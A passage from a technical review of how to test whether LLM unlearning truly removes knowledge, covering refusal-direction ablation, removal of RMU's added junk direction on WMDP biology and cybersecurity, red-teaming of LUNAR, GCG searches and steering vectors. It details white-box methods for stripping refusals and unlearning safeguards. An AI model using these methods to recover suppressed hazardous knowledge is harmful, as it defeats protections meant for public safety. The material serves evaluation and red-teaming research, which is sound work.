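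Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 matched sets of prompts to compare the two kinds of refusal. Each set includes one prompt that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, often because the prompt asks about something fictional, and one that it should refuse for safety reasons. In six models, the two refusal directions had a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Ablating the safety direction removes only the part of the "don't know" shift that lies along it. At a cosine of 0.75, √(1 − 0.75²), or 66%, of the shift's length remains. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds only partial overlap between the directions for harm, missing knowledge and ambiguous questions. A tester whose model says "I don't know" should therefore include questions that the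 model declines for lack of knowledge.

The two sets of prompts should also differ as little as possible apart from whether the model refuses them. Arditi and colleagues concede that their direction might represent harm or danger, since one set is harmful and the other is not. *ALTSTEER* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. Similarly, to isolate missing knowledge, Son and colleagues pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one that has nearly the same wording.

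### Ablation that does too little or too much

The same ablation method can badly damage one model while barely affecting another. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) ablated refusal directions only at the last layer. Llama-3.2-3B still began 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, while half of Gemma-2-9B's outputs degenerated into repetition.

At the last layer the effect has an exact formula. Apart from a rescaling that leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, ablation subtracts

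√d × cos(h, r) × f

from the token scores. Here d is the number of entries in the hidden state, and f lists the scores that the output layer would assign to the direction r itself. The cosine sets the strength of the edit, and it should be near zero on harmless text. But last-layer hidden states share a large common component, and the refusal direction often overlaps with it. The three-number example has this fault. The average harmless state, (2, 2, 2), has a component of 2.8 along r, so ablation changes it to (2, 0.32, −0.24).

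This overlap explains both failures. The edit distorts ordinary text, and in Gemma-2-9B the distortion is large enough that the model outputs the same few tokens at every step. Because r has a fixed length, any part of it that lies along the common component leaves less to separate refusals from answers, which weakens the edit's effect on refusals. Dang and Ngo therefore subtract from r its component along the harmless average before ablating. This reduced refusals at the start of Llama-3.2-3B's answers from 86% to 19%, and collapse in Gemma-2-9B from 50% to 1%.

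The formula doesn't hold at earlier layers, so it can only suggest why an ablation across all layers might fail. Dang and Ngo also found that their edits changed MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points but rewrote up to 88% of a model's free-text answers to harmless requests. Any tester who checks for damage only with multiple-choice questions could therefore miss it.

### Why the test supplies almost nothing

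The instructions in the recipe don't need to mention the forgotten subject or answer questions about it. The tester doesn't need the original model either, which is the other main source from which answers could leak into the test. Ablation then subtracts the same direction for every question. If the model names Canberra afterwards, the answer cannot have come from an instruction such as a request about the benefits of college.

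Finding the refusal direction could leak a small amount of information about the forget set in two ways. First, collections of harmful instructions include requests about biological weapons and computer intrusion, though a tester working with WMDP can leave these out. Second, choosing the best of 160 candidate directions by their scores on the forget set could supply up to log₂ 160, or about 7.3 bits. This is small compared with the 2,546 bits in the WMDP biology answer key, and choosing by refusal alone, as Arditi and colleagues do, avoids it. Questions about invented countries are especially suitable for finding a "don't know" direction because they have no answers to leak.

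Ablation can raise an unlearned model's score even when no knowledge remains, because it also makes the model guess. "I don't know" shares almost no words with a TOFU answer, so its ROUGE score is close to zero, and even a made-up answer will score higher. The fair comparison is with a model that was never trained on the forgotten data but had the same refusal training and then the same ablation. A rise in the unlearned model's score is evidence of retained knowledge only if it is larger than the rise in this model's score.

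### When a null result counts

If the forget-set score doesn't change when the tester ablates the direction, the knowledge may be gone, or the ablation may have failed to switch off refusal. To rule out the second explanation, the tester has to show that the direction controls refusal on held-out prompts, which were not used to find or choose it. With the direction ablated, the model should answer held-out prompts that it used to refuse, including ones it declined for lack of knowledge. It should also still write normally on harmless prompts. If it keeps refusing, the unchanged score isn't evidence about whether the model still has the knowledge.

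The tester should run this check on the unlearned model, since unlearning can change how a model refuses. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes unlearning variants that use a refusal vector. One made the model refuse harmless instructions, and another stopped it from refusing harmful ones. A direction that worked on the original model may have no effect after such training.

A refusal direction measured in one prompt format may be irrelevant to a benchmark that uses another, so the formats have to match. Łucki and colleagues trained a model to refuse biology questions using only prompts in the chat format. The model scored 28.7% on WMDP in that format and 46.8% without it.

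Even a null result that passes these checks, such as the one from an unlearned model discussed later, rules out only this kind of refusal as the reason the model doesn't give the answers. Another form of suppression may still be the cause.

### Which unlearning methods the test suits

The test suits methods that teach a model to decline, such as IDK ("I don't know") training. When IDK training uses DPO, it also makes the true answer less likely. Removing the refusal direction may not undo that change, so one should expect only a partial recovery even if all the knowledge survives.

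In Łucki and colleagues' DPO model, ablating a separate direction at each layer recovered 62% of the lost biology accuracy in the main experiment and 77% in the best of the variants described earlier. Ablation at a single layer brought accuracy to no more than about 38%. But these directions came from prompts on the unlearned topic, so they may capture effects of the training besides refusal. A direction from unrelated instructions would supply less information and might also recover less accuracy.

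Models that reason in writing before they answer may be harder to test. *R-TOFU* (2025) compares training such a model to refuse flatly with training it to write reasoning that ends in uncertainty, and finds that the second method produces better unlearning. Dang and Ngo found that last-layer ablation works on behaviour determined at a few tokens, but much less well on behaviour spread through a text. A refusal that builds up over several paragraphs may therefore survive the removal of one direction.

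Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU don't teach a model to refuse, so there is no reason to expect the refusal direction to matter for them. Ablating RMU's own direction is a different test, and a more successful one.

### LUNAR and its red-teaming

One method builds unlearning directly out of the difference in means. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, compute the vector

v = average over reference prompts − average over forget-set prompts

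where the reference prompts are either harmful requests that the model refuses or questions about fictitious things that it says it can't answer. They then retrain one matrix in a middle layer so that its output on forget-set prompts shifts by v, while its output on retain-set prompts stays the same. They tested LUNAR on PISTOL, a benchmark of contracts between invented companies. Asked for the date of a contract, the unlearned Llama-2-7B replied that it could not determine it. Every other weight in the model is unchanged, which already makes suppression the likelier explanation.

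Shen and colleagues nevertheless report that LUNAR withstands white-box attacks. They made a sturdier version by editing several layers (three for Llama-2-7B). Skipping those layers raised the forget-set score, a word-overlap measure, only from 0.007 to 0.117, and subtracting v gave a score of 0.000. They suggest that the region of hidden states that produces refusals is broad while the region for a particular fact is narrow, so subtracting v doesn't return a state to exactly where it was.

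An independent red-teamer later attacked the single-layer version of LUNAR, also on Llama-2-7B and PISTOL, and recovered far more.

| Attack | What the red-teamer supplied | Questions answered correctly at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | About 5% |
| Ablating the main direction of the weight change | The original model's weights | 100% |
| Ablating the difference between refused and answered prompts | Forget-set questions without their answers, and other questions | 45% |
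| Reinforcement learning | A pass or fail for each sampled answer, judged against the correct one | 60% |

The 45% result is the most informative. The red-teamer computed the average difference in activations at each of the 32 layers between forget-set prompts the model refused and other prompts it answered. The difference was by far the largest at layer 22, which LUNAR had edited. Ablating this difference direction at layer 22 at half strength brought back the answers, while stronger ablation produced garbage and weaker ablation produced fluent but wrong replies. Choosing the strength by its results adds at most a few bits of information about the answers, and if unlearning had removed the answers, neither the prompts nor the unlearned model could have supplied them.

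The refused prompts were all about the contracts, so this vector was not purely a refusal direction. Its cosine with the main direction of the weight change was 0.988, which means it was nearly the same as LUNAR's own edit. A direction computed from unrelated refusals would make a cleaner test but might recover less. LUNAR's v adds the average refusal state and subtracts the average forget-set state, and removing refusal undoes only the addition.

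Ablating the main direction of the weight change required the original model, but the same direction was used for every question, so it is unlikely to have carried the separate contract details. The reinforcement learning result is weaker evidence that the unlearned model kept the knowledge, even though its score was higher than the 45%. The training changed the weights, and each pass or fail gave the model some information about the correct answer. It could only reinforce answers that the model had already produced, and a model with no knowledge of a contract would rarely produce its exact date. But some PISTOL questions have only two possible answers, so a model could guess and then learn from the marks. Before this training, the model answered about 30% of the questions correctly at least once in 16 attempts, and some of those answers may also have been guesses.

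The red-teaming doesn't directly contradict Shen and colleagues' result, because they subtracted the full vector from a model with three edited layers, while the red-teamer subtracted half of a similar vector from a model with one edited layer. Shen and colleagues note that training never moves the hidden states exactly as far as intended, so subtracting all of v may overshoot. It is still unknown whether subtracting half the vector would also defeat the three-layer version.

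## Removing the direction that unlearning added

RMU adds a direction to the hidden states, and a tester can find and ablate it in much the same way as a refusal direction. On WMDP's biology questions, this can restore all the accuracy that RMU removed.

### How RMU changes the hidden states

Before training starts, the developer draws a random vector u of length one, which stays fixed from then on. For each token t in a forget-set text, the forget loss is the squared distance between the hidden state at a chosen layer and a much longer vector, c·u:

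forget loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − c·u‖²

The retain loss has the same form, but it runs over retain-set tokens and its target is the original model's hidden state:

retain loss = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_original(t)‖²

Training minimises the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. For Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues choose layer 7 and set c to 6.5 and α to 1,200. They update only layers 5, 6 and 7, and only the feed-forward blocks within them, where they believe the model stores its knowledge.

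The training doesn't use the WMDP questions. The biology forget set consists of research papers, including the papers experts used to write the questions, and the retain set is Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues also collected a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU worked better when the retain set was far from the forbidden topic. However, this made the unlearning less precise, and scores on MMLU's virology and computer security exams fell sharply.

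In July 2024, two researchers compared the hidden states of the published RMU version of Zephyr with those of the original on hazardous prompts. The hidden states diverged abruptly at the output of layer 7 (the input to layer 8), where the norm of the RMU model's hidden states became much larger. The researchers concluded that RMU mostly works by adding a large "junk" vector to the residual stream whenever the context is hazardous.

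A single word can trigger this effect. In one biology question that Łucki and colleagues examined, the layer-7 states looked ordinary until the first token of a technical term. From that token on, almost all of them pointed in a similar direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8 between them. This did not happen in the original model. Even when asked a harmless question about protecting oneself from bacteria, the RMU model begins with sensible advice on washing hands, then misspells words and ends in nonsense. Łucki and colleagues suspect that each trigger word the model writes adds more junk to its context, creating a feedback loop.

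### Why the answer can survive

An example with invented numbers shows how RMU can meet most of its objective without erasing anything. Suppose a hidden state in the original model has length 2, is perpendicular to u, and consists entirely of information useful for finding the answer. Its squared distance from the target, 6.5u, is 2² + 6.5² = 46.25. If training only adds 6.5u to the state, the squared distance drops to 2² = 4, which is 91% of the possible reduction, and all the information useful for finding the answer remains.

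But the model can't use the answer properly, because each layer of Zephyr rescales the hidden state to a standard length before processing it, and the useful part now makes up only 2/√46.25, or 29%, of that length. Ablating u removes the junk, so after rescaling the useful part makes up the full length again.

If training brought the forget loss to zero, every forget-set token would have the state c·u. Ablating u would turn each of these states into the zero vector, leaving nothing to recover. Ablation can therefore succeed only to the extent that useful information remains in directions other than u.

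Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, treat this remainder as a small random error, so that each forget-set state equals c·u + ε. Whatever the question, the token scores then scatter around those that c·u alone would produce. They predicted that the model would become less confident, and tested this by having Zephyr write 30 tokens in reply to each of 3,260 WMDP questions. The highest score at each token was lower after RMU.

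They also argue that a larger c makes the scores more random. This part of the argument is weaker because it relies on how much u varies between random draws, but u is fixed by the time the model runs. In their experiments, a larger c does lower WMDP accuracy further, but it also lowers MMLU accuracy more.

The size of ε matters most for ablation. When c was 5 or 10, the average hidden state of a forget-set text had a cosine close to 1 with u. But even at a cosine of 0.99, a state of length 6.5 has a remainder of length 0.9, and averaging over a text's tokens hides how they differed. These measurements therefore don't rule out a remainder that still holds answers.

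### One direction for the whole model

The two researchers estimated the junk direction by running both models on a set of hazardous prompts and averaging the difference between their hidden states at the last token. They did this separately for biology and cybersecurity, then ablated both directions throughout the RMU model. The model then wrote coherent text, and its hidden states were again similar to the original model's in direction and length.

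Even when the ablated model produced coherent text, it was not always correct. For one biology question that the original model had answered, the ablated model replied fluently that no answer was known. On the benchmark, ablation recovered about 71% of the lost biology accuracy and 45% of the lost cybersecurity accuracy.

The researchers concluded that RMU has a shallow part, which is the junk that ablation removes, and a deep part, which is whatever keeps the remaining knowledge inaccessible after the junk is gone.

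The researchers suggested a possible cause for the deep part. RMU retrains the weights that determine what a neuron writes to the residual stream, but not the weights that determine when it fires. A neuron that used to contribute something useful on hazardous text would still fire there, but would write junk instead. Ablation could delete the junk but not restore the lost contribution. Their preliminary experiments on this hypothesis were inconclusive.

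### A direction for every layer

Łucki and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of Zephyr's layers. They ran the original and unlearned models on multiple-choice questions that a GPT-4 model had written from the forget-set papers, averaged the differences between the two models at each layer, and ablated each direction at its own layer. They did the same for models unlearned with NPO and DPO.

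The gap recovered is the score regained in a test divided by the score lost through unlearning. For NPO on biology, for example, it is (45.1 − 29.5) / (64.4 − 29.5), or 45%.

| | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology accuracy before ablation | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Biology accuracy after ablation | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Biology gap recovered | – | 101% | 45% | 62% |
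| MMLU, before and after ablation | 58.1% | 57.1%, 57.3% | 52.1%, 45.6% | 49.7%, 46.7% |
| Cybersecurity accuracy before ablation | 42.6% | 27.7% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Cybersecurity accuracy after ablation | – | 41.6% | 23.4% | 36.9% |
| Cybersecurity gap recovered | – | 93% | None | 37% |

The MMLU row is for the models that had unlearned biology. For RMU, 101% means full recovery, since the ablated model answered only about four more of the 1,273 questions correctly than the original did. MMLU hardly changed, so the ablation did little harm to the model's other abilities.

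This result is evidence against a large deep part. If RMU had destroyed important contributions from some neurons, ablation could not have restored them, yet both scores recovered almost completely. The part that had seemed deep was probably junk that the first experiment failed to remove. But both scores come from multiple-choice tests, which may miss some damage because choosing the right option is easier than writing the answer unaided.

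The results for NPO and DPO are harder to interpret because ablation also lowered their MMLU scores. Removing a direction that overlaps with abilities the model needs can damage the model while also exposing some of its knowledge, so the 45% for NPO may understate how much knowledge is still in the weights.

The NPO cybersecurity result shows that a score can mislead without the MMLU score beside it. Ablation at every layer broke the model, reducing its MMLU score to 25.6%, about the level of guessing, so its 23.4% on cybersecurity is no evidence that the knowledge was gone. Ablation at layer 15 alone left MMLU at 55.4% and raised the cybersecurity score slightly, from 32.7% to 35.0%. Small gains like this are hard to interpret because the original gap was less than ten points and the standard error is about one point.

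Łucki and colleagues take NPO's resistance as a sign of deep unlearning. However, they report that fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored the biology score for all three methods. Those examples covered general biology and came from papers outside the forget set, so they are unlikely to have taught the model everything it regained. NPO may instead suppress knowledge in a way that no single direction per layer captures. NPO has no fixed target vector, and ablation at any one layer recovered little from either NPO or DPO.

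### What the extra directions supply

Łucki and colleagues report that ablating a single direction across all layers gave 54.2% on biology, while ablating a separate direction for each layer gave 64.7%. The extra ten points might come from removing more of what unlearning added, or from answers leaking in through the extra directions, which have more than enough capacity to encode them.

But most of these vectors were unnecessary. Ablation at only layers 5, 6 and 7, the three that RMU had retrained, was enough for full recovery, and ablation at only layer 7 reached 56.7%. One direction may not be enough because each retrained layer can add its own junk, and a direction measured after layer 7 reflects only the total. The two experiments also used different prompts, so part of the difference may come from a better estimate of the direction.

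Ablation is also poorly suited to supplying answers itself. The ReFT edits described earlier could store hundreds of answers because training let them change the activations by a different amount for each prompt. Ablation sets the component along the chosen direction to zero for every question, so anything that distinguishes two questions must come from the unlearned model's own computation.

The averaged directions could still reflect what the prompts had in common, which here included the topic and the multiple-choice format. This might raise the score by a few points for a model that handles the format badly, but it is very unlikely to explain RMU's rise from 29.9% to 64.7%, which required about 440 more correct answers.

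RMU also makes the test unusually easy to interpret, because the ideal direction to ablate is u itself. The developer draws u before training, so even a perfect estimate of it would contain no biology. Anyone who knows how u is drawn can guess most of it without a model or any prompts. Li and colleagues draw each entry uniformly between 0 and 1 before scaling, so all the entries are positive, and u has a cosine of about 0.87 with the vector whose entries are all equal. Ablating that vector would halve the length of a junk vector along u, and leaked answers could not explain any resulting rise in accuracy.

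The variant that doesn't use the original model recovered between 65% and 72% of RMU's lost biology accuracy. It also reduced MMLU to 52.4% with the Wikipedia contrast and 53.7% with the MMLU contrast, compared with 56.8% when the direction came from both models. So the directions that recovered less biology accuracy also did more damage elsewhere. Imprecise directions would have both effects, since the contrast between hazardous questions and Wikipedia articles includes topic and format as well as junk. If the missing accuracy were instead due to answers that only the original model could supply, that wouldn't explain why MMLU fell as well.

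Zephyr's hidden states for the start token and the first line break are so extreme that they distort the average used to estimate the direction, and Łucki and colleagues had to discard such outliers. They also tried the first principal component, the direction along which the pooled states of the two models varied most. Ablating it brought RMU to 53.7% when the questions were in the chat format, but only 34.1% when they were not. A tester should also ablate random directions for comparison. A later replication, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, did this and found no significant recovery.

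### Avoiding the trigger

If particular words trigger the junk, disguising those words should also restore the answers. Łucki and colleagues first inserted stray characters into the biology questions at regular intervals, which made no significant difference. They then used the layer-7 direction to find the words that triggered the junk and altered only those. With these changes, the RMU model scored within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on the same altered questions.

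The alterations contained no facts, so this supports the ablation result, but they could still have made the correct answers easier to guess. If the correct option tends to contain the most hazardous wording, it will also tend to have the most alterations, and a model could learn to favour it from the examples in its context or because it favours unusual text. Running a never-exposed model on the altered questions would settle the matter. The same questions raised the scores of the NPO and DPO models and of an RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model, but either explanation could account for that.

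The model's free writing recovered less fully than its multiple-choice score. Łucki and colleagues measured the perplexity of the original model's answers. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. It was about 1,600 times higher under the RMU model than under the original on unaltered questions, and still about 16 times higher on altered questions.

They also gave the RMU model the beginning of a correct answer to continue, but it produced nonsense however much of the answer they supplied. This failure was not the strong evidence of removal it would normally be, because the junk prevented the model from using any text about the topic, including text the tester had just provided. Before taking such a failure as evidence, a tester should check that the model can still use the information it receives.

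### The developers' reply

Li and colleagues had already run white-box tests. They trained linear probes on every layer, got accuracy only slightly above chance, and concluded that RMU does more than hide information superficially. They also tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an automated search for extra prompt tokens that make a chosen reply more likely, on one biology prompt and one cybersecurity prompt. GCG succeeded against the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, in under 50 steps, but failed against the RMU version after 2,500.

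Huu-Tien and colleagues offer an explanation for GCG's failure. The search relies on gradients, which estimate how changing a token would affect the reply. If the hidden state is close to c·u whatever the prompt, these gradients are near zero and give the search little guidance. Łucki and colleagues got around this by also optimising their prefix to match the original model's hidden states at layers 5 to 7. RMU's resistance to the standard search therefore didn't prove that the knowledge was missing. This defence doesn't work against ablation, which doesn't search for a prompt.

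One of RMU's developers welcomed the July 2024 experiment but replied that their paper had focused on a different threat setting, in which a company keeps the weights on its own servers, lets customers fine-tune the model, and can apply unlearning after each fine-tuning. The developer also wondered whether RMU should still count as an unlearning method, and suggested that "circuit breaking", the name of a later technique built on RMU, might describe it better. According to a later comment, the paper had acknowledged RMU's weakness to white-box attacks and tested it by fine-tuning.

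The point about the threat is fair, since customers without the weights can't ablate a direction. But when Li and colleagues presented CUT, an earlier version of their method, they had made the broader claim that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge from a model altogether. Ablation is direct evidence against that claim for RMU.

In the fine-tuning experiment, Li and colleagues trained the model on the cybersecurity forget set, which restored its score on the cybersecurity questions. This showed that RMU does not protect a model with public weights. It could not provide the same evidence that the knowledge had been there all along, because the forget set contains the material the model was meant to forget, and the model could have relearned the answers from it.

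### Later versions of RMU

With the target length c fixed at 6.5, RMU works when the chosen layer is between 3 and 10 but not when it is later. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that hidden states in the later layers are already longer than 6.5 before unlearning, and that the forget loss then fails to converge. Their Adaptive RMU sets the target length to a multiple of the original hidden state's length, five times in their main results. At layer 7, it reduced Zephyr's biology score to 23.7%, compared with 28.8% for their run of ordinary RMU, but its MMLU score was also lower, at 55.0% compared with 56.8%.

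Researchers still use both the original RMU and Adaptive RMU as baselines, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). Adaptive RMU changes the length of the junk vector but still uses one fixed direction. Ablation removes everything along a direction, whatever its length, so there is no obvious reason why Adaptive RMU should resist ablation better than the original.

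Other work tries to reduce RMU's side effects. *Improving the Robustness of Representation Misdirection for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that a single forget-set word in an otherwise harmless question can make an RMU model misbehave. It compares such words to backdoor triggers and proposes random noise as a remedy. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces RMU's indiscriminate push with one aimed at selected features, because forbidden and permitted knowledge can overlap in the hidden states.

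Ablation could be harder to interpret if unlearning pushed activations in a more selective direction. RMU's random direction seems to overlap little with anything the model uses, since removing it left MMLU scores intact. A direction built from meaningful features might overlap with the knowledge being suppressed, so ablating it could remove some of that knowledge along with the suppression.

A developer could also make ablating a single direction insufficient by pushing the activations for different forget-set texts towards different vectors. With ten perpendicular vectors used equally often, their average has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them, and ablating it would leave 95% of each vector's length. To detect this, a tester would have to check both the average difference between the two models and how the differences vary from prompt to prompt.

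## Adding a steering vector

Directional ablation removes a different amount from each hidden state, whereas activation steering moves them all by the same amount:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is its strength. A negative α subtracts v. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes the usual v, which is a difference in means. The refusal direction is also a difference in means, so a tester can use one measurement for both ablation and steering.

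Ablating a direction and subtracting a steering vector give different results when hidden states normally have some component along the direction. Suppose the original model's state for the question about Australia is (3, 1), where the second number is again the pull towards "I don't know". Unlearning raises that number by 3, giving (3, 4). Ablation would set the second number to 0, below its normal value of 1, while subtracting (0, 3) would return the state to (3, 1). But if unlearning moved another question's state only from (3, 1) to (3, 2), the same subtraction would overshoot to (3, −1).

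Steering can therefore undo a shift more exactly than ablation, but only at the right strength. The tester also has to choose which layers and tokens to steer. The choice of layer can matter a lot. Chen and colleagues used the noise-based vectors described earlier to steer a TOFU model that had unlearned two authors by gradient ascent. Steering at layer 12 raised the score from 0.503 to 0.590, while steering at layer 6 lowered it to 0.394. They report that steering at early layers can reduce a model's output to random characters.

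A tester can steer only the first token of the answer, which strongly influences the rest, or every token the model writes. Steering every token makes more sense when the suppression keeps returning, as it does each time an RMU model writes a trigger word, but it does more damage if the vector is imprecise.

### Anonymised steering

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, were the first to use steering to recover knowledge from unlearned models. Their main target was a version of Llama-2-Chat that had unlearned everything about Harry Potter. They wrote 62 short questions that the original model could easily answer, such as who Harry's best male friend is. For each question Q they then made anonymised versions, with ordinary names in place of those from the books, and computed a separate vector at each layer:

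s(Q) = h(Q) − average of h over the anonymised versions of Q

The anonymised questions call for the same kind of answer as the real one, so the subtraction leaves roughly what the name "Harry Potter" contributes to the hidden state. Seyitoğlu and colleagues added this vector just before the model's final layer with a strength of 2, and only for the first token of the answer. The prompt already contained the opening words of a reply, so the next token had to begin the answer itself.

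They sampled 2,000 answers to each question, at a setting that makes unlikely words more common. An attacker who doesn't know the right answer could pick whichever one comes up most often, so they scored each answer by the frequency of its most common word, ignoring words such as "the". They measured how well this score separates correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.98 for the original model, 0.75 for the unlearned model and 0.92 for the unlearned model with steering, so steering recovered about 74% of the AUC lost to unlearning.

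This AUC doesn't measure how often the model is right. If the correct name appears in 5% of the samples and no wrong name appears in more than 1%, an attacker can still identify the correct name. The AUC was 0.75 before steering, so the unlearned model already leaked answers. For a few questions, steering made the correct answer slightly less frequent.

### What a question's own vector can reveal

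Anonymised steering computes a separate vector for each question, but it uses only the unlearned model, so no answer can come from the original model. At a strength of 2, it replaces the hidden state h(Q) with 3h(Q) − 2 × the anonymised average, which amplifies what the name contributed. If the model then answers "Ron", its hidden state already contained some trace of that answer.

However, the trace may come from a clue in the question rather than a remembered fact. A Korean name, for example, suggests that someone's mother tongue is Korean. The vector amplifies such clues along with any real knowledge. A model never exposed to the material would benefit from them too, so it would make a good control. Where no such model exists, as with Harry Potter, a tester can at least leave out questions whose wording hints at the answer.

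These vectors also steer the model towards the topic in general. Peleg and colleagues computed them in ten chat models for 96 questions about Harry Potter and 100 about TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had never encountered. They divided each set into ten batches, averaged the direction of the vectors within each batch, and measured how far apart the averages were. In Llama-2-7B, the mean squared distance was 0.80 for Harry Potter and 1.54 for TOFU, where perpendicular averages would give 2. The averages were also further apart for TOFU in the other nine models.

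Peleg and colleagues conclude that the vectors cluster because a model has knowledge of the subject, and scatter when it lacks that knowledge. But all the Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world, while the TOFU questions are about dozens of unrelated people. Vectors for the same few characters would probably point in similar directions even in a model with no knowledge of them. The texts in this experiment also included the answers. A fairer comparison would use a single invented world that was absent from the models' training data.

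### Why it failed on narrower facts

Seyitoğlu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 40 TOFU questions about two authors and on 20 single facts they had changed with ROME. ROME edits a model's weights to replace one fact, such as a person's nationality, with another.

| What the model unlearned | Original model | Effect of anonymised steering |
|---|---|---|
| The Harry Potter series | Llama-2-Chat | AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.92 |
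| Two invented authors (TOFU) | Phi-1.5 | Correct answers became rarer or stayed as rare for almost all questions |
| Single facts, each replaced by a false one | GPT2-XL | The false answer became less likely, but the true one did not return |

They attribute the difference to the breadth of the topic. A model has learned about Harry Potter from books, scripts, articles and blog posts, so it has many associations between him and his best friend, and steering towards the topic can restore some of them. A TOFU author may be linked to a birthplace by only one sentence in the training data.

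This explanation is plausible, but the experiments differed in more than breadth. Each used a different model, and Phi-1.5 and GPT2-XL are both much smaller than Llama-2-Chat. Each also used a different unlearning method, which may matter more. The Harry Potter model had been trained on text that replaced names from the books with generic terms, so it had learned to treat Harry as if he were anyone. The anonymised vector points from "anyone" to Harry, which is almost exactly the opposite of that training.

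With other methods, the same vector could strengthen the suppression. Suppose a question about an invented country produces the state (0, 0), while the question about Australia produces (3, 4). The name then contributes both the answer and the suppression. Adding twice the difference to the Australia state gives (9, 12), where the value for "I don't know" is still larger. This could explain why correct TOFU answers often became rarer. It doesn't explain the ROME result, since exaggerating the name's contribution should have made the false answer more likely.

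Breadth alone also doesn't guarantee success. Peleg and colleagues applied anonymised steering to models that had unlearned Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare by five methods. Their AUC compares steered with unsteered outputs, so it isn't comparable with the 0.92 above. The AUC after gradient ascent was at chance level (0.5) in eight of nine runs and below that in the ninth. It ranged from 0.62 to 0.95 after the other methods. It never exceeded 0.51 for models that had unlearned nothing.

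These higher figures don't necessarily show recovery. Llama-2 had a steering AUC of 0.71 after RMU, but RMU had left its score on the Harry Potter forget set unchanged at 0.131, so steering had nothing to restore. The failures after gradient ascent are also ambiguous. The steered answers contained none of the expected words, possibly because training without a retain loss had damaged the model's ability to write about these topics at all.

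Xiang and colleagues also tested models that had unlearned two TOFU authors, and recovered much of the lost knowledge with a different kind of vector. This is the best evidence that breadth isn't the whole explanation.

### A vector from unlearning other facts

Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on TOFU, then used DPO to make the models answer "I don't know" about two of the authors. They began by comparing hidden states for the same question before and after unlearning. Through roughly the first two-thirds of Qwen's layers, the states pointed in nearly the same direction, and they diverged sharply only in the later layers. Xiang and colleagues divided the change for each question into two parts:

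change for question i = g + εᵢ

where g is the average change over all questions and εᵢ is specific to question i. For most of the languages they tested, the size of g was similar at every layer, while the question-specific part grew towards the output.

The similarity of the early states doesn't prove that the facts survived, because states with a cosine close to 1 can still differ in ways that matter, as with RMU. Xiang and colleagues caution that similarity doesn't directly measure whether a model retrieves knowledge. They also found that unlearning didn't return the states to those of Qwen before any TOFU training. But the unlearned model still knew the other 198 authors, which could explain the difference. A model trained on only those 198 authors would be the right comparison.

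The more useful finding is that part of the change is common to all questions, because this lets a tester measure it on other authors and reverse it on the target authors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose some other authors from the retain set and make the original model unlearn them by the same method. The result is an auxiliary model.
2. Run the original and auxiliary models on questions about these other authors. At each layer, record the hidden state at the last token of each question and scale it to length one.
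3. Subtract the original model's scaled states from the auxiliary model's, add up the differences over all the questions, and scale the sum to length one. This gives one direction g for each layer.
4. Ask the unlearned model about the target authors. At several consecutive layers, and for every token it writes, subtract g in proportion to the length of the hidden state:

h′ = h − α‖h‖g

When α is 0.5, the tester subtracts a vector half as long as the hidden state. In the two-number example, the suppressed state (3, 4) has length 5. If g is (0, 1) and α is 0.8, the tester subtracts (0, 4), which leaves (3, 0).

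The tester uses questions about the target authors only in the last step and never runs the original model on them. At each layer, g is the same for every question. As with refusal ablation, some of the gain may come from guessing. The fair comparison is therefore with a never-exposed model that had the same refusal training and has the same g subtracted.

Xiang and colleagues describe an attacker who can change the unlearned model's activations and knows what kind of facts it has unlearned. However, their procedure also needs the original model, both to create the auxiliary model and to compare with it, so it suits a developer or auditor better than an outsider who has only the published weights.

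### How much came back

Xiang and colleagues used a separate language model to judge whether the given answer and the true one imply each other. Native speakers checked its judgements on 50 samples in each language. Checking for mutual implication works better than measuring word overlap for free-text answers, since a correct answer may be worded quite differently from the reference.

Qwen, trained on the English version of TOFU, scored 93% on the forget set before unlearning and about 3% afterwards. Steering at the middle and later layers recovered roughly half of the lost accuracy. On 40 questions, that would be about 18 more correct answers, far more than guessing would likely produce. In Gemma, steering recovered about 90%.

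The vectors came only from English questions, but they also restored answers in Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Xiang and colleagues then computed vectors from Chinese questions instead, and in another experiment replaced DPO with gradient ascent or NPO. The table shows the best recovery in each language.

| Model, unlearning method and source of the vector | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
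|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO, Chinese questions | 68% | 50% | 42% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemma, gradient ascent, auxiliary unlearning | 56% | 81% | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Gemma, NPO, auxiliary unlearning | 69% | 63% | 58% | 66% | 51% |

The vectors' transfer to languages with other scripts suggests that they reverse something unlearning does in every language. If they worked by carrying English words or phrases, they should have helped much less in those languages. Unlearning can also transfer between languages. When Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen on TOFU in Turkish, it could answer only 11% of the questions in English, yet unlearning in English reduced its Turkish score by 55 points. The two languages must share some of the computation that produces the answer.

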